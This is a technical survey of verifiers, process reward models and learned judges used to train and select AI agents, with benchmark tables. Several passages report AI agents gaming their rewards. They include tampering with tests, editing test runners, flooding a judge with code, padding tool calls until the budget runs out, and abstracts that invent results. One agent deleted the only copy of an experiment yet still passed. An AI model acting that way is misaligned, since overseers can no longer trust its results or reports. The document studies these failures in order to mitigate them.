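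Experiments with other verifiers make the inference plausible. *Gaia2* (2026), a paper on a benchmark for agents, describes a training run in which a language model judged part of each attempt. The agent learned to put strings of increasingly complex code into its messages and files, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to accept failures. Adding a style check stopped this. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model against deliberately weakened verifiers while an exact verifier scored every output. In every repetition with one of the weakened verifiers, the true reward ended lower than in a run trained on the exact reward.

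The verifier's quality matters a great deal. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two training verifiers against a panel of stronger judges. With GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with the panel on 76 to 82 percent of verdicts, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's scores soon levelled off. The reward and the panel's scores rose together with GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the panel on 92 percent of verdicts.

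Good selection doesn't guarantee a good training reward. Shum and colleagues had two reading verifiers that improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. As training rewards, one led to steady improvement and the other caused training to collapse. Selection depends only on which attempt comes first, whereas training uses every score. Suppose an agent makes four attempts, two correct and two wrong:

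| Verifier | Correct attempts | Wrong attempts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.7 | 0.625 |

Both verifiers choose the same correct attempt. But if training reinforces attempts that score above the average, training with verifier B's scores reinforces both wrong attempts and discourages one of the correct ones.

Shum and colleagues got the best results by adding the reading score to a test result. A passing attempt received 1 plus its reading score, and a finished attempt that failed received only its reading score. As in Behavioral Self-Rewarding, no failed attempt could score higher than a passing one. The agent trained with this combined reward fixed 54.8 percent of bugs in SWE-bench Verified with one attempt at each, compared with 51.8 percent when it trained on tests alone. The experiment doesn't show whether agents learned to write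 more confident summaries.

Agents can game tests too. The Qwen Team (2026) found in *The Verification Horizon* that some coding agents looked up the original fix online, tampered with tests or edited the program that ran them. After the team filtered out poor tasks and monitored the agents' behaviour, the rate of tasks resolved by such means fell from 28.57 to 0.56 percent across three benchmarks, and the rate resolved honestly rose from 40.22 to 60.53 percent.

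### Scout: learning from annotated mistakes

R2E-Gym trained its reading verifier only on whether each attempt succeeded. Labels for each step give more information about why an attempt succeeded or failed. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) used such labels to train Scout, a verifier with 4 billion parameters.

People marked the first mistake in each trajectory, and every step was labeled correct or incorrect. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote an explanation for each label. Scout was trained on 1,904 of these trajectories, all from software engineering and terminal work. It first learned to imitate the explanations, then went through reinforcement learning on its own verdicts.

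The reward for this second stage could itself have been hacked. Most steps in a trajectory are correct. If the reward were the average of two shares, the correct steps that Scout labels correct and the wrong steps that it labels wrong, then calling every step correct would earn 0.5 without finding a single mistake. Rahman and colleagues multiplied the shares instead:

step score = share of correct steps recognized × share of wrong steps caught

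Calling every step correct now scores zero on a failed trajectory. A verifier that recognizes 80 percent of the correct steps and catches a third of the wrong ones scores 0.27. Under the average, it would have scored 0.57, barely more than one that calls every step correct. The step score makes up 70 percent of the full reward, and the other 30 percent depends on whether Scout judges the whole trajectory correctly.

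For selection, Scout scores each attempt by its probability of judging it correct. All verifiers in this comparison chose from the same attempts:

| Method | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (89 tasks) | SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, single attempt | 81.8% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash as verifier | 80.9% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Scout | 90.2% | 78.0% |

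Scout leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by about five tasks on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. That is a good result for such a small model, but most of its training trajectories came from the same kind of work. If they included some of the same tasks, familiarity could explain part of the gain. On SWE-bench Verified, Scout leads Gemini 3 Flash by only three tasks in 500. On BixBench, which tests data analysis in biology, a field absent from Scout's training, Scout raised success from 50.1 to 53.2 percent.

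In these results, an attempt counts as a success if it passes the final check. Rahman and colleagues found that a passing attempt can still do serious harm. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment, and the benchmark still scored the task as solved. The selection results don't show whether Scout would avoid choosing such a run.

### SWE-Verifier: checking only some actions

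Choosing among finished attempts requires running all of them, and it can't stop an agent before a bad action. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) moved the choice to individual actions. Its 4-billion-parameter verifier scores the action the agent proposes, and the agent carries out the action if the score is high enough. Otherwise the agent proposes alternatives, and the verifier picks the best.

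The training data came from 500 successful trajectories by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. At each step, Zou and colleagues sampled five actions from stronger and weaker models, removed near-duplicates and ran the rest. GPT-5.6 then scored the actions based on their results. This produced 30,000 labelled actions from 6,000 steps. When the verifier is in use, the agent hasn't taken the action yet, so the verifier has to predict its result.

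The table gives results on SWE-bench Verified for two agents. A cost of 1.00 means the cost of one attempt without any checking.

| What the system checks | MiniMax-M2.7, bugs fixed | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, bugs fixed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.5% | 1.00 | 72.6% | 1.00 |
| Three finished attempts, judged by the agent's own model | 75.9% | 3.50 | 74.3% | 4.19 |
| Every action, judged by the agent's own model | 75.3% | 3.35 | 72.7% | 3.99 |
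| Every action, judged by an untrained 4B model | 76.4% | 2.26 | 72.5% | 2.03 |
| Some actions, judged by an untrained 4B model | 76.9% | 1.20 | 73.6% | 1.17 |
| Some actions, judged by SWE-Verifier | 77.2% | 1.09 | 74.3% | 1.13 |
| Perfect choice among three attempts | 82.2% | 3.00 | 80.6% | 3.00 |

SWE-Verifier checked alternatives at fewer than 4 percent of steps, or between one and two steps per task. The main argument for checking selectively is that it saves computation. With MiniMax, the gain was only 1.7 points, or about nine more bugs fixed, and repeated runs varied by around a point. Most of the gain also appears with the untrained model. Zou and colleagues tuned the threshold for checking on 202 of the same 500 tasks, which may slightly inflate the MiniMax results, and they did not count the small verifier's computation.

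Checking more often can lower performance. On those 202 tasks, the agent reached 68.5 percent without a verifier. With a simpler trained version of the verifier, it reached 72.3 percent when 0.5 percent of steps were checked, but 67.2 percent when every step was checked. Zou and colleagues suggest that the verifier's training examples were too different from the choices it was later used to judge. It was trained to compare varied actions from several models, whereas one agent's alternatives often differ only slightly.

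An action-level verifier would be more useful to the software company than these benchmark gains suggest. It could flag a plan to delete customer records before the agent carries it out. However, Zou and colleagues tested it on coding tasks, where a bad action usually only wastes time.

### How accurately reward models rank tool calls and trajectories

Coding agents' work can be checked with tests, but builders of agents that book flights or search databases often have to rely on a model's judgement alone. Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model to Critique Them All*, trained a family of judges for these agents called ToolRM. They had five models respond to requests from seven public datasets, scored each response by how closely its tool calls matched a reference, and used the scores to make 30,000 pairs of better and worse responses. They trained the judge to compare two responses because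 an earlier version, which predicted the score of a single response, had only learned to imitate the distribution of scores.

On a benchmark of 2,983 pairs, training raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy from 57.6 to 71.9 percent. The trained model was right about 90 percent of the time on requests that needed several calls at once, but only 52.1 percent on tasks with several turns of conversation. A pair counted as correct only if the model picked the better response in both orders, so guessing independently each time would score 25 percent.

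Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, the general reward model that MetaScale used, came close with 70.2 percent overall and did better on the multi-turn tasks, with 59.8 percent. The comparison slightly favours it because it scores each response separately, so its preference can't change with the order of the responses. Using ToolRM to choose among 16 responses raised accuracy on another set of tool-use tasks by only 3.2 points over a single response, and by 1.3 points over choosing with the untrained model.

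Whole trajectories are harder to compare. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark of 1,171 pairs of tool-using trajectories on which guessing would score 50 percent. In many pairs, the worse trajectory is plausible but flawed. Panels of language models labeled the pairs, and people who checked a sample mostly agreed with each other on which trajectory was better.

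| Judge | Average | Hard multi-turn planning | Safety refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus (language model) | 70.0% | 68.8% | 55.9% |
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (reward model) | 69.2% | 65.0% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 (language model) | 68.5% | 45.8% | 84.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (reward model) | 65.9% | 61.4% | 53.9% |

No judge did well in every category. GPT-5 was the best at recognizing a proper refusal of a harmful request but did worse than guessing on hard multi-turn planning. The refusal category has only 51 pairs, so its percentages are rough.

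Wang and colleagues report that accuracy drops sharply when the input exceeds 32,000 tokens, with several judges falling below chance. The longest trajectory has under 30,000 tokens and the averages are below 7,000, so few pairs can be that long and the size of the drop is uncertain. Verifiers can be trained to handle long trajectories. When Shum and colleagues raised their reading verifier's limit from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, selection improved from 67.4 to 74.4 percent, largely because the shorter limit had left most attempts without a score.

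Some of the errors that judges made on Plan-RewardBench would be easy to exploit. When no tool was needed, judges often preferred an agent that called tools anyway over one that answered directly, a tendency Wang and colleagues call "effort bias". Judges also gave credit for repeating a failed call unchanged, and for completing the original plan after the user had changed the request. An agent trained on such judgements could learn to take actions that don't help the user.

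Giving the judge access to the agent's files lets it check claims for itself, but Han, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *SkillTV-Bench* that access alone isn't enough. Without tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 92 percent of successful attempts but also about 80 percent of failed ones. With tools and the files, it still accepted about two thirds of the failed attempts. Written instructions on what to inspect, refined using earlier mistakes, raised its overall accuracy from 43.8 to 58.6 percent. Choosing among ten attempts with these instructions nearly doubled the success rate, from 22.9 to 45.5 percent, even though the judge still misjudged about two in five attempts.

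## AgentPRM: training an agent against a learned step score

Most verifiers for coding agents only choose among an agent's proposals. AgentPRM, a 2025 method, also trains the agent on scores from a *process reward model*, which scores each step rather than only the finished attempt. In one experiment, after enough training, the agent got worse while its score kept rising.

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) tested the method on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. A typical goal is to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. The agent types commands such as "go to shelf 1" until it succeeds or uses up 30 turns. The contents of a cabinet stay hidden until the agent goes to it or opens it (*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, 2026). Much of the work is therefore searching in sensible places.

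### From finished attempts to step scores

The policy and the scorer are both Llama models with 3 billion parameters. The policy first learns to imitate example games, and the method then repeats this loop:

1. Run the policy on the training games and record every step and the final result. Each complete attempt is a *rollout*.
2. Give each step a target, the average later success of all rollouts that took the same action after the same history.
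3. Train the scorer to predict these targets.
4. Train the policy to write steps with high scores, with a KL penalty for moving away from the previous round's policy.

Suppose four rollouts begin identically and all open the microwave next. If three of them finish the task, opening the microwave gets a target of 0.75 before discounting. The method discounts later rewards, so with a discount factor of 0.95 per turn and ten more turns to each success, the target would be 0.75 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.45.

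An average over four rollouts is a rough estimate of a step's success rate. If the true rate is one half, at least three of the four rollouts will succeed about 31 percent of the time. A step that occurs in only one rollout gets a target based on that single result, so Choudhury ran the policy several times on each game to get more repeated steps.

The target also depends on what the policy usually does next. In the customer case, searching the export logs would get a low target if the agent then tended to misread them. The correct score for a step therefore changes as the agent improves, so a scorer that was accurate at first can become outdated.

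The scorer's loss for a target t and a prediction q is

loss = −[t × ln q + (1 − t) × ln(1 − q)]

For a target of 0.75, the loss is 0.56 if the model predicts 0.75, 0.69 if it predicts 0.5, and 0.79 if it predicts 0.95, so the loss is lowest when the prediction equals the target.

In step 4, the policy writes two responses to a situation from the recorded games. The scorer ranks them, and the DPO loss makes the higher-scoring one more probable. Neither response is tried in the game, so an overrated action is rewarded whether or not it would have worked. The KL penalty therefore measures divergence from the previous round's policy, whose rollouts supplied the scorer's training data.

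### Success over three rounds

The table shows success on 134 games with unfamiliar layouts. Best-of-16 here chooses among 16 responses at every turn, not among finished games.

| Policy | Success alone | Success with best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 64.9% | 67.9% |
| After round 1 | 73.9% | 84.3% |
| After round 2 | 85.8% | 88.8% |
| After round 3 | 88.1% | 91.0% |

The third round added only three games, which may be due to chance, but the overall rise from 87 games to 118 is not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both strong models at the time, solved 65.7 percent and 76.1 percent with the same prompt and no training on the game. More recent training methods do better, also with small models. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) reports 96.1 percent on ALFWorld with a 7-billion-parameter model and 90.1 percent with a 1.5-billion-parameter one.

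The scorer's quality does not fully explain the first round's modest result. Best-of-16 with the same scorer raised the round-1 policy's success rate from 73.9 to 84.3 percent, so the scorer contained useful information that training had not passed on to the policy. Even a good scorer is of little use in training if the policy rarely proposes actions that deserve high scores. Choudhury then repeated the first round with the same starting policy and scorer, but drew half of the training situations from an expert's games, and success peaked at 82 percent. In another version, the training prompt told the policy to try different strategies, and success reached 84 percent.

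### Success falls while the process reward rises

Choudhury also trained a policy for longer against a scorer built from 10,000 rollouts. After 400 training steps, the policy's success rate began to fall, dropping from 82 to 70 percent. Yet the process reward on validation data rose throughout, so the policy had not merely memorized its training situations.

Choudhury calls this reward hacking. It is overoptimization, but if the run started from the 64.9 percent policy, the final policy was still better than the initial one, so this would not yet count as hacking under Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's stricter definition. The paper doesn't describe what the agent did to earn the extra score.

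Choudhury trained scorers on 10,000 and 70,000 rollouts to find out whether more data would help, but the results do not settle the question. The paper shows success and process reward side by side only for the smaller set, and uses the 70,000-rollout scorers to compare two training losses. It also attributes its main results to 10,000 rollouts per round in one place and to 70,000 in another.

Another experiment suggests that 10,000 rollouts are too few. With a scorer trained on that many, the success rate dropped from 64 to 32 percent before recovering. Choudhury then mixed each target with a second estimate, based on 70,000 rollouts, of how much the step improved a moderately good reference policy's chance of success. The success rate then rose steadily to 82 percent over 700 training steps, although the reference policy succeeded only 65 percent of the time. Better data probably helped,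 but the mixed target also rewards something slightly different, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of more rollouts.

Choudhury also trained an ensemble of scorers on different parts of the data, hoping that they would disagree once the policy began to exploit one of them, but all their scores went up together. The scorers apparently still shared a bias, and splitting the data gave each one less to learn from.

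The reliable way to test the agent is to have it play the game and count its successes. This is easy in ALFWorld, but the software company would have to wait eight months to count its renewals.

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, found the same pattern in a newer agent and could see what it was doing. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to edit film trailers. Its reward combined the quality of the finished edit with scores for each turn from Gemini 3.8 Flash, which encouraged inspecting the footage and reasoning about it. The turn scores kept rising, but the quality scores declined after about 30 updates. The agent had learned to go on gathering evidence until its budget ran out:

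| Training reward | Overall quality (0 to 1) | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts cut off by the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final result only | 0.413 | 52 | 0.3% |
| Final result plus turn scores | 0.334 | 166 | 44.1% |
| Same, with turn scores phased out | 0.447 | 100 | 6.2% |

In the last version, the weight of the turn scores fell to zero between updates 20 and 30, after which training rewarded only the result. The agent kept some of the useful habits it had learned earlier. Zhao and colleagues chose this interval after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong, so a builder with a new task would have to find the right interval again. That run also shows that including the final result in the reward, as iStar does, may not stop an agent from exploiting the step scores. Turn scores were most useful on the longest type of task, where even the fixed weight beat training on results alone, 0.239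 to 0.201.

### Retraining the scorer on fresh rollouts

AgentPRM's main defence is to start another round, in which the new policy plays the games and a new scorer learns from those rollouts. As with iStar, actions that the old scorer overrated should now turn up in failed attempts and get low targets. Choudhury reports that retraining allowed further improvement after each plateau. The new rollouts also contained more successes, which may explain why the policy improved faster in the second round than in the first.

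In *RLAnything*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of updating the judge that scores each step. They trained a 7-billion-parameter agent on ALFWorld, rewarding each step with the final result plus the average of three verdicts from a 14-billion-parameter judge. With a fixed judge, success on unfamiliar games rose from 44.9 to 59.3 percent. Training the judge alongside the agent raised this to 61.8 percent, about three more games out of 134. On familiar games, updating the judge made a larger difference, raising success from 51.1 to 55.6 percent.

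Their update cannot directly correct the judge's most consistent mistakes, because it compares the verdicts on a step with one another. A verdict is either 1 or −1, and its reward is the verdict multiplied by the step's total reward. Suppose an attempt fails, which counts as −1, and the judge's three verdicts on one step are 1, 1 and −1. The step's total reward is −1 plus the mean verdict of 1/3, or −0.67. The two favourable verdicts therefore receive −0.67 and the unfavourable one 0.67, so the judge learns to be more critical. But if all three verdicts are favourable, they receive the same reward and the judge learns nothing from that step.

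Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used a gold reward model to test repeated retraining, much as Gao and colleagues did for a single round. In each of four rounds, they used the gold model to compare new pairs of responses from the latest policy, trained a small Bradley–Terry model on the comparisons, and then trained the policy against that smaller model. The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank from round to round, though most methods improved little after the third. Some overoptimization remained after the fourth round with every method.

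Two of their findings are relevant to AgentPRM's design. Training the scorer on comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones. Restarting from the original policy each round was also safer than continuing from the last one, because a badly overoptimized policy often failed to recover. AgentPRM continues from its last policy, so it is very important to stop each round before success falls. But their experiments used single responses to instructions, and a game agent that restarted every round might lose skills that took a long time to learn.

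With 70-million-parameter scorers, averaging the scorers from all rounds did no better than using only the newest one. Averaging helped more at 160 million parameters.

### Absolute scores and the Bradley–Terry loss

AgentPRM trains its scorer to predict a success rate but uses it only to rank responses to the same situation. A Bradley–Terry model learns this kind of ranking, so Choudhury tried one. This version pairs actions that followed the same history and whose success rates differ by at least a set margin, then trains the scorer on these pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

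With 70,000 rollouts, the two losses led to similar success. Choudhury suggests that the Bradley–Terry version had too little data, because it has to discard every situation that the policy reached only once.

The two scorers learn different things. Suppose that early in the customer's case, searching the logs leads to success 75 percent of the time and offering a discount 50 percent. After the agent mistakenly deletes some of the customer's data, the rates are 20 and 5 percent. A scorer trained on absolute rates can learn that the case is now much less likely to succeed, which would be a reason to hand it to a person. A scorer trained with the Bradley–Terry loss learns only that searching beats discounting in both situations. The loss sets no common zero point for scores across the two situations, and it treats a lead of 25 points the same as a lead of 15.

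The absolute loss barely penalizes the scorer for failing to tell similar actions apart. If the scorer predicted 62.5 percent for both early actions, it would not rank them, and the average loss would be 0.66. Perfect predictions would rank them correctly but lower the loss only to 0.63. The Bradley–Terry loss for the same pair is 0.69 when the scores are equal and approaches zero as the scorer separates them.

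*AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) presents a different method with the same name. Its scorer learns both the absolute success rate and the change in that rate from one step to the next. If the predicted chance of success rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the step's progress is 0.2. The scorer guided a search that kept the eight best partial attempts and tried eight continuations of each. With a 3-billion-parameter agent, the success rate in the WebShop simulation was 76.0 percent, compared with 54.5 percent for a scorer that learned only the absolute rate. In BabyAI, a simple grid world, its advantage was less than one percentage point. Some of the gain may come from a different way of estimating the success rates. The change between steps measures the quality of an action only if the environment is predictable, because otherwise it also includes luck.

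Neither loss prevents overoptimization. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a policy held whole conversations with a simulated user while a preference reward model scored its replies. The policy's results on MindEval, a separate evaluation, improved at first, then declined while the reward model's scores kept rising. The policy had learned to ask several questions in one reply and phrase questions as lists of options.

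### AgentRM: training the scorer and leaving the agent alone

A builder can instead improve the scorer and leave the policy unchanged. In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld, a text game of science experiments. They trained either the policy or a reward model on one task and tested it on all three. The reward model picked the best of five attempts. The table shows the change in score, in points.

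| Trained on | Trained part | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Policy | +3.6 | −34.3 | −44.4 |
| WebShop | Reward model | +9.0 | +5.7 | +16.3 |
| ALFWorld | Policy | −8.4 | +36.5 | −33.2 |
| ALFWorld | Reward model | −2.1 | +7.0 | −0.1 |
| SciWorld | Policy | −42.7 | −35.1 | +20.9 |
| SciWorld | Reward model | 0.0 | +4.8 | +14.4 |

Training the policy worked better on ALFWorld and SciWorld themselves, but it severely damaged performance on the other tasks. The reward model did little harm on any task, partly because it only selects among attempts by an unchanged agent, so even a useless scorer returns an average attempt. This doesn't explain why a scorer trained on shopping raised performance on SciWorld by 16.3 points, so some of what the scorer learned must have carried over.

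Xia and colleagues built three kinds of scorer from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

- The *explicit* scorer learns absolute values. An agent explores each training task as a branching tree, and the scorer learns to predict the average result of the attempts that pass through each point.
- The *implicit* scorer learns only from the results of complete attempts and scores steps by a log-probability ratio, as iStar's scorer does.
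- The *judge* has no extra training. A prompt shows it five attempts and asks which is best.

They trained the first two on WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld, then tested all three on those tasks and six new ones. The agent was an untrained Llama model, and most scores measure how much of the task it completed.

| Selection | All nine tasks | ALFWorld | BabyAI (new) | PDDL planning puzzles (new) | ToolQuery (new) |
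|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy attempt | 52.7 | 51.1 | 52.1 | 37.7 | 76.1 |
| Explicit, best of 5 | 61.5 | 67.7 | 70.6 | 33.3 | 82.1 |
| Implicit, best of 5 | 54.7 | 61.8 | 58.2 | 26.0 | 81.2 |
| Judge, best of 5 | 52.1 | 59.0 | 58.3 | 22.9 | 83.1 |

The explicit scorer gained about 10 points on the new tasks and 8 on the familiar ones, with larger test sets given more weight. The judge was competitive only on tool use. All three did worse than a greedy attempt on the planning puzzles, possibly because the attempts available to them were worse. Xia and colleagues don't report results for a random pick from the same five attempts, which would have shown how much of each result was due to the scorer.

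The explicit scorer can also guide a search through partial attempts, which raised its overall score to 63.3. This search compares situations reached through different actions, so it requires absolute scores.

The same scorer, trained on an 8-billion-parameter agent's attempts, raised the average score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama agent from 62.4 to 74.9. It also raised the average score of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen agent by 7.2 points, but lowered that agent's ToolQuery score from 80.0 to 48.3.

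On the planning puzzles, the explicit scorer's choices kept improving with more candidates, while the implicit scorer's eventually got worse. The judge gained little, partly because long lists of attempts did not fit in its input.

The explicit scorer relied mostly on the agent's actions. When Xia and colleagues trained and tested it without the agent's written thoughts, the overall score fell only from 61.5 to 61.1. Removing the environment's replies as well lowered it to 58.3. Confident summaries, which seemed to influence R2E-Gym's reading verifier, could not influence a scorer that read only actions, but an agent trained against such a scorer could still learn actions that it overrates. Xia and colleagues did not train a policy with reinforcement learning and left that to future work.

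## Scientific Judge: rewarding research ideas by predicted preference

The value of a research idea can take years to show, because someone has to run the experiments and publish the results, and other researchers have to find them useful. Several groups have therefore trained models to predict which ideas people will favour, and some have used these predictions as rewards for agents that write ideas.

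### Learning from citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations to measure the quality of ideas. They took 2.1 million preprints published through 2024, paired papers from the same subfield and roughly the same date, and labelled the more cited paper as better. They kept a pair only if the lead was at least eight citations and at least 30 percent of the higher count. This produced 720,341 pairs, 83 percent of them from physics.

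Scientific Judge is a language model that reads the titles and abstracts of two papers, writes out its reasoning, and predicts which paper has more citations. It is trained with reinforcement learning, receiving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It does not score individual papers.

The table shows the accuracy of the 30-billion-parameter version. As in ToolRM's benchmark, an answer counted as correct only if it was right in both orders, so random guessing would score 25 percent.

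| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from before 2025 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Biology preprints | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Review scores at ICLR, a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Papers from before 2025, training on computer science only | 69.7% | 76.4% |

Training also raised the judge's accuracy from 69.6 to 81.4 percent on papers from September to December 2025, after the underlying model was released, so the improvement was not simply due to memorizing which papers were popular. Training on computer science alone raised accuracy in mathematics, physics and the other fields too, though less than training on all of them.

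These pairs are fairly easy to judge, however. In the citation tests, the better paper had at least twice as many citations as the other. The ICLR pairs came from the highest- and lowest-rated tenths of submissions, with a median gap of 6.1 points on a ten-point scale.

Papers are also cited for reasons unrelated to the quality of their ideas, and a judge that predicts citations well will sometimes rely on those reasons. In one test pair, the judge correctly chose Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models over a paper about a tool for extracting information from documents, partly because of the report's "brand power". Fame can't explain all of the judge's accuracy, because training also helped on pairs of papers linked to the same faculty member.

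### Rewarding ideas by win rate

The second model, Scientific Thinker, reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up study. Nobody has cited these imaginary papers, so the judge has to supply the reward. The policy writes eight ideas for each paper, a 4-billion-parameter Scientific Judge compares every pair, and each idea earns the share of its rivals that it beats:

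reward = rivals beaten / (G − 1)

Here G is the number of ideas in the group. In a group of four, an idea that beats two of its three rivals gets 2/3, or 0.67. Ideas that beat three, one and no rivals get 1, 0.33 and 0.

The average of these four rewards is 0.5, as it would be for any four ideas. Each of the six comparisons produces exactly one win, and an idea's reward is its number of wins divided by three, so the four rewards add up to 2. In general, a group of G ideas shares G(G − 1)/2 wins. Dividing by G − 1 gives a total reward of G/2, so the average is 0.5.

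The reward therefore ranks the ideas within a group but doesn't measure whether ideas improve overall. The average win rate would stay at 0.5 if every idea became twice as good or if every idea became worthless. This constant average removes a warning sign that was available with AgentPRM, whose process reward rose while its success rate fell. To detect any change, researchers have to compare the trained policy's ideas with those of a fixed opponent.

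The win rate also doesn't measure how much better one idea is than another. Because training divides rewards by their spread within the group, four ideas that the judge ranks consistently always get learning signals of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. (The win rates are less spread out if the judge's preferences form a cycle.) An idea that beats three near-copies only because its title is catchier can therefore be reinforced as strongly as a breakthrough. The KL penalty, with a coefficient of only 0.001, probably does little to prevent this.

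### Whether Scientific Thinker's ideas improved

Tong and colleagues used the untrained policy as the fixed opponent. For each of 200 papers, the trained and untrained policies both proposed an idea, and GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose the better one by majority vote. The trained 30-billion-parameter policy won 81.5 percent of the comparisons, and the 4-billion-parameter policy won 76.5 percent. The results were similar for 200 papers published after the training period.

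The panel was only partly independent of the judge. Its members were different models and provided no rewards during training, but they received the same prompt as the judge, with instructions to choose the paper that "has a higher citation count". Both could therefore favor an idea that merely sounds citable. Tong and colleagues point out that the panel was right about 84.4 percent of pairs of real papers. That is weaker evidence of how well it judges abstracts from a policy trained to score highly with a similar judge.

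In another experiment, they repeated the training with an ordinary 4-billion-parameter judge that had never trained on the citation pairs. The larger policy still won 73.0 percent of its comparisons, compared with 81.5 percent with Scientific Judge. This suggests that nearly three quarters of its lead over an even split came from training against a general-purpose model's opinion rather than from learning about citations.

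The winning abstracts also report experiments that never took place. In one published example, the trained policy's abstract proposes a way to make a model explore more during reinforcement learning, and describes gains in mathematics and code as if someone had measured them. Gemini 3 Pro preferred this idea partly because it was "better-branded". The untrained policy invented results too, and Tong and colleagues do not report whether training made this more common. But the reward creates an incentive to invent results, since the policy can claim strong ones without running any experiments. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has carried out any of the ideas.

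### IdeaReward: scoring proposals without their results

In *IDEAREWARD*, Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed the results from the papers before training their scorer. A language model rewrote each paper as a proposal with a title, a research question, motivations, methods and an experimental plan. For the benchmark, it also removed the names the authors had given their methods.

IdeaReward is a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on 19,670 pairs of ideas, with versions built on 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models. Of these pairs, 8,697 were labelled by conference decisions and 5,487 by citations. The other 5,486 are synthetic, and include human ideas paired with ideas from a language model, and sound ideas paired with versions deliberately made less novel, feasible, significant or clear.

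The benchmark uses later papers. The table shows how often each scorer picked the better of two ideas, where guessing would score 50 percent. For the last two columns, experts decided which idea was better, and each column has only 50 pairs.

| Scorer | Conference decisions | Citations | Human against model | Model against model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IdeaReward (Qwen) | 67.8% | 72.4% | 98% | 94% |
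| Qwen3.8-27B with a prompt | 62.8% | 57.6% | 81% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 with a prompt | 58.0% | 58.8% | 79% | 82% |
| Scientific Judge | 51.6% | 60.6% | 20% | 52% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | 50.4% | 47.3% | 21% | 71% |

Scientific Judge does much worse here than in its own tests, even on citations. The papers in each citation pair are very close in topic, and the proposals contain no results or brand names. The format also differs from its training data, so the comparison is a little unfair. But the ideas that Scientific Thinker writes about a single paper are probably close to one another too, so an accuracy near 60 percent may be a better guide to the quality of Scientific Judge's rewards than 83 percent. Scientific Judge also mostly preferred the language model's ideas where experts preferred the human ones. This bias is worrying because the judge is used to train a language model.

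IdeaReward may have the opposite bias, because the human idea counted as better by default in some of its training pairs. Xin and colleagues tested this on 60 pairs in which they had checked that the model's idea was better. IdeaReward chose correctly in 77 percent of them, so it doesn't just detect human authorship. The drop from 98 percent suggests that authorship has some influence, although these pairs may also have been harder.

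Xin and colleagues then used IdeaReward for best-of-n selection. For each of 60 topics, it picked one of seven ideas, and two experts compared its choice with GPT-5.5's. They preferred IdeaReward's choice 19 times and GPT-5.5's 11 times, with 30 ties. This difference could easily be due to chance. IdeaReward clearly beat a general reward model, by 31 to 7, but the study did not compare it with a random pick.

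Xin and colleagues also gave four other evaluators 50 ideas from already public papers. The evaluators rated between 42 and 100 percent of the ideas as novel. One found the original paper for 80 percent of the ideas and still rated them all as novel. An agent rewarded by such an evaluator could earn high rewards by reinventing published work.

### TIGER: one researcher's taste, with checks against polish

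Citations and conference decisions average over many people's opinions. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead trained a separate reward model for each of five raters (two PhD students and three language models). Each rater scored the same 2,000 ideas, written in response to 400 real research requests. The reward models learned to predict both the ratings and the ranking of the ideas for each request. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, a predicted rating has a fixed zero, so the average can rise or fall during training.

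The table shows how well the reward models ordered pairs of ideas that one of the students had rated differently.

| Source of the training ratings | Accuracy for student 1 | Accuracy for student 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| Student 2 | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

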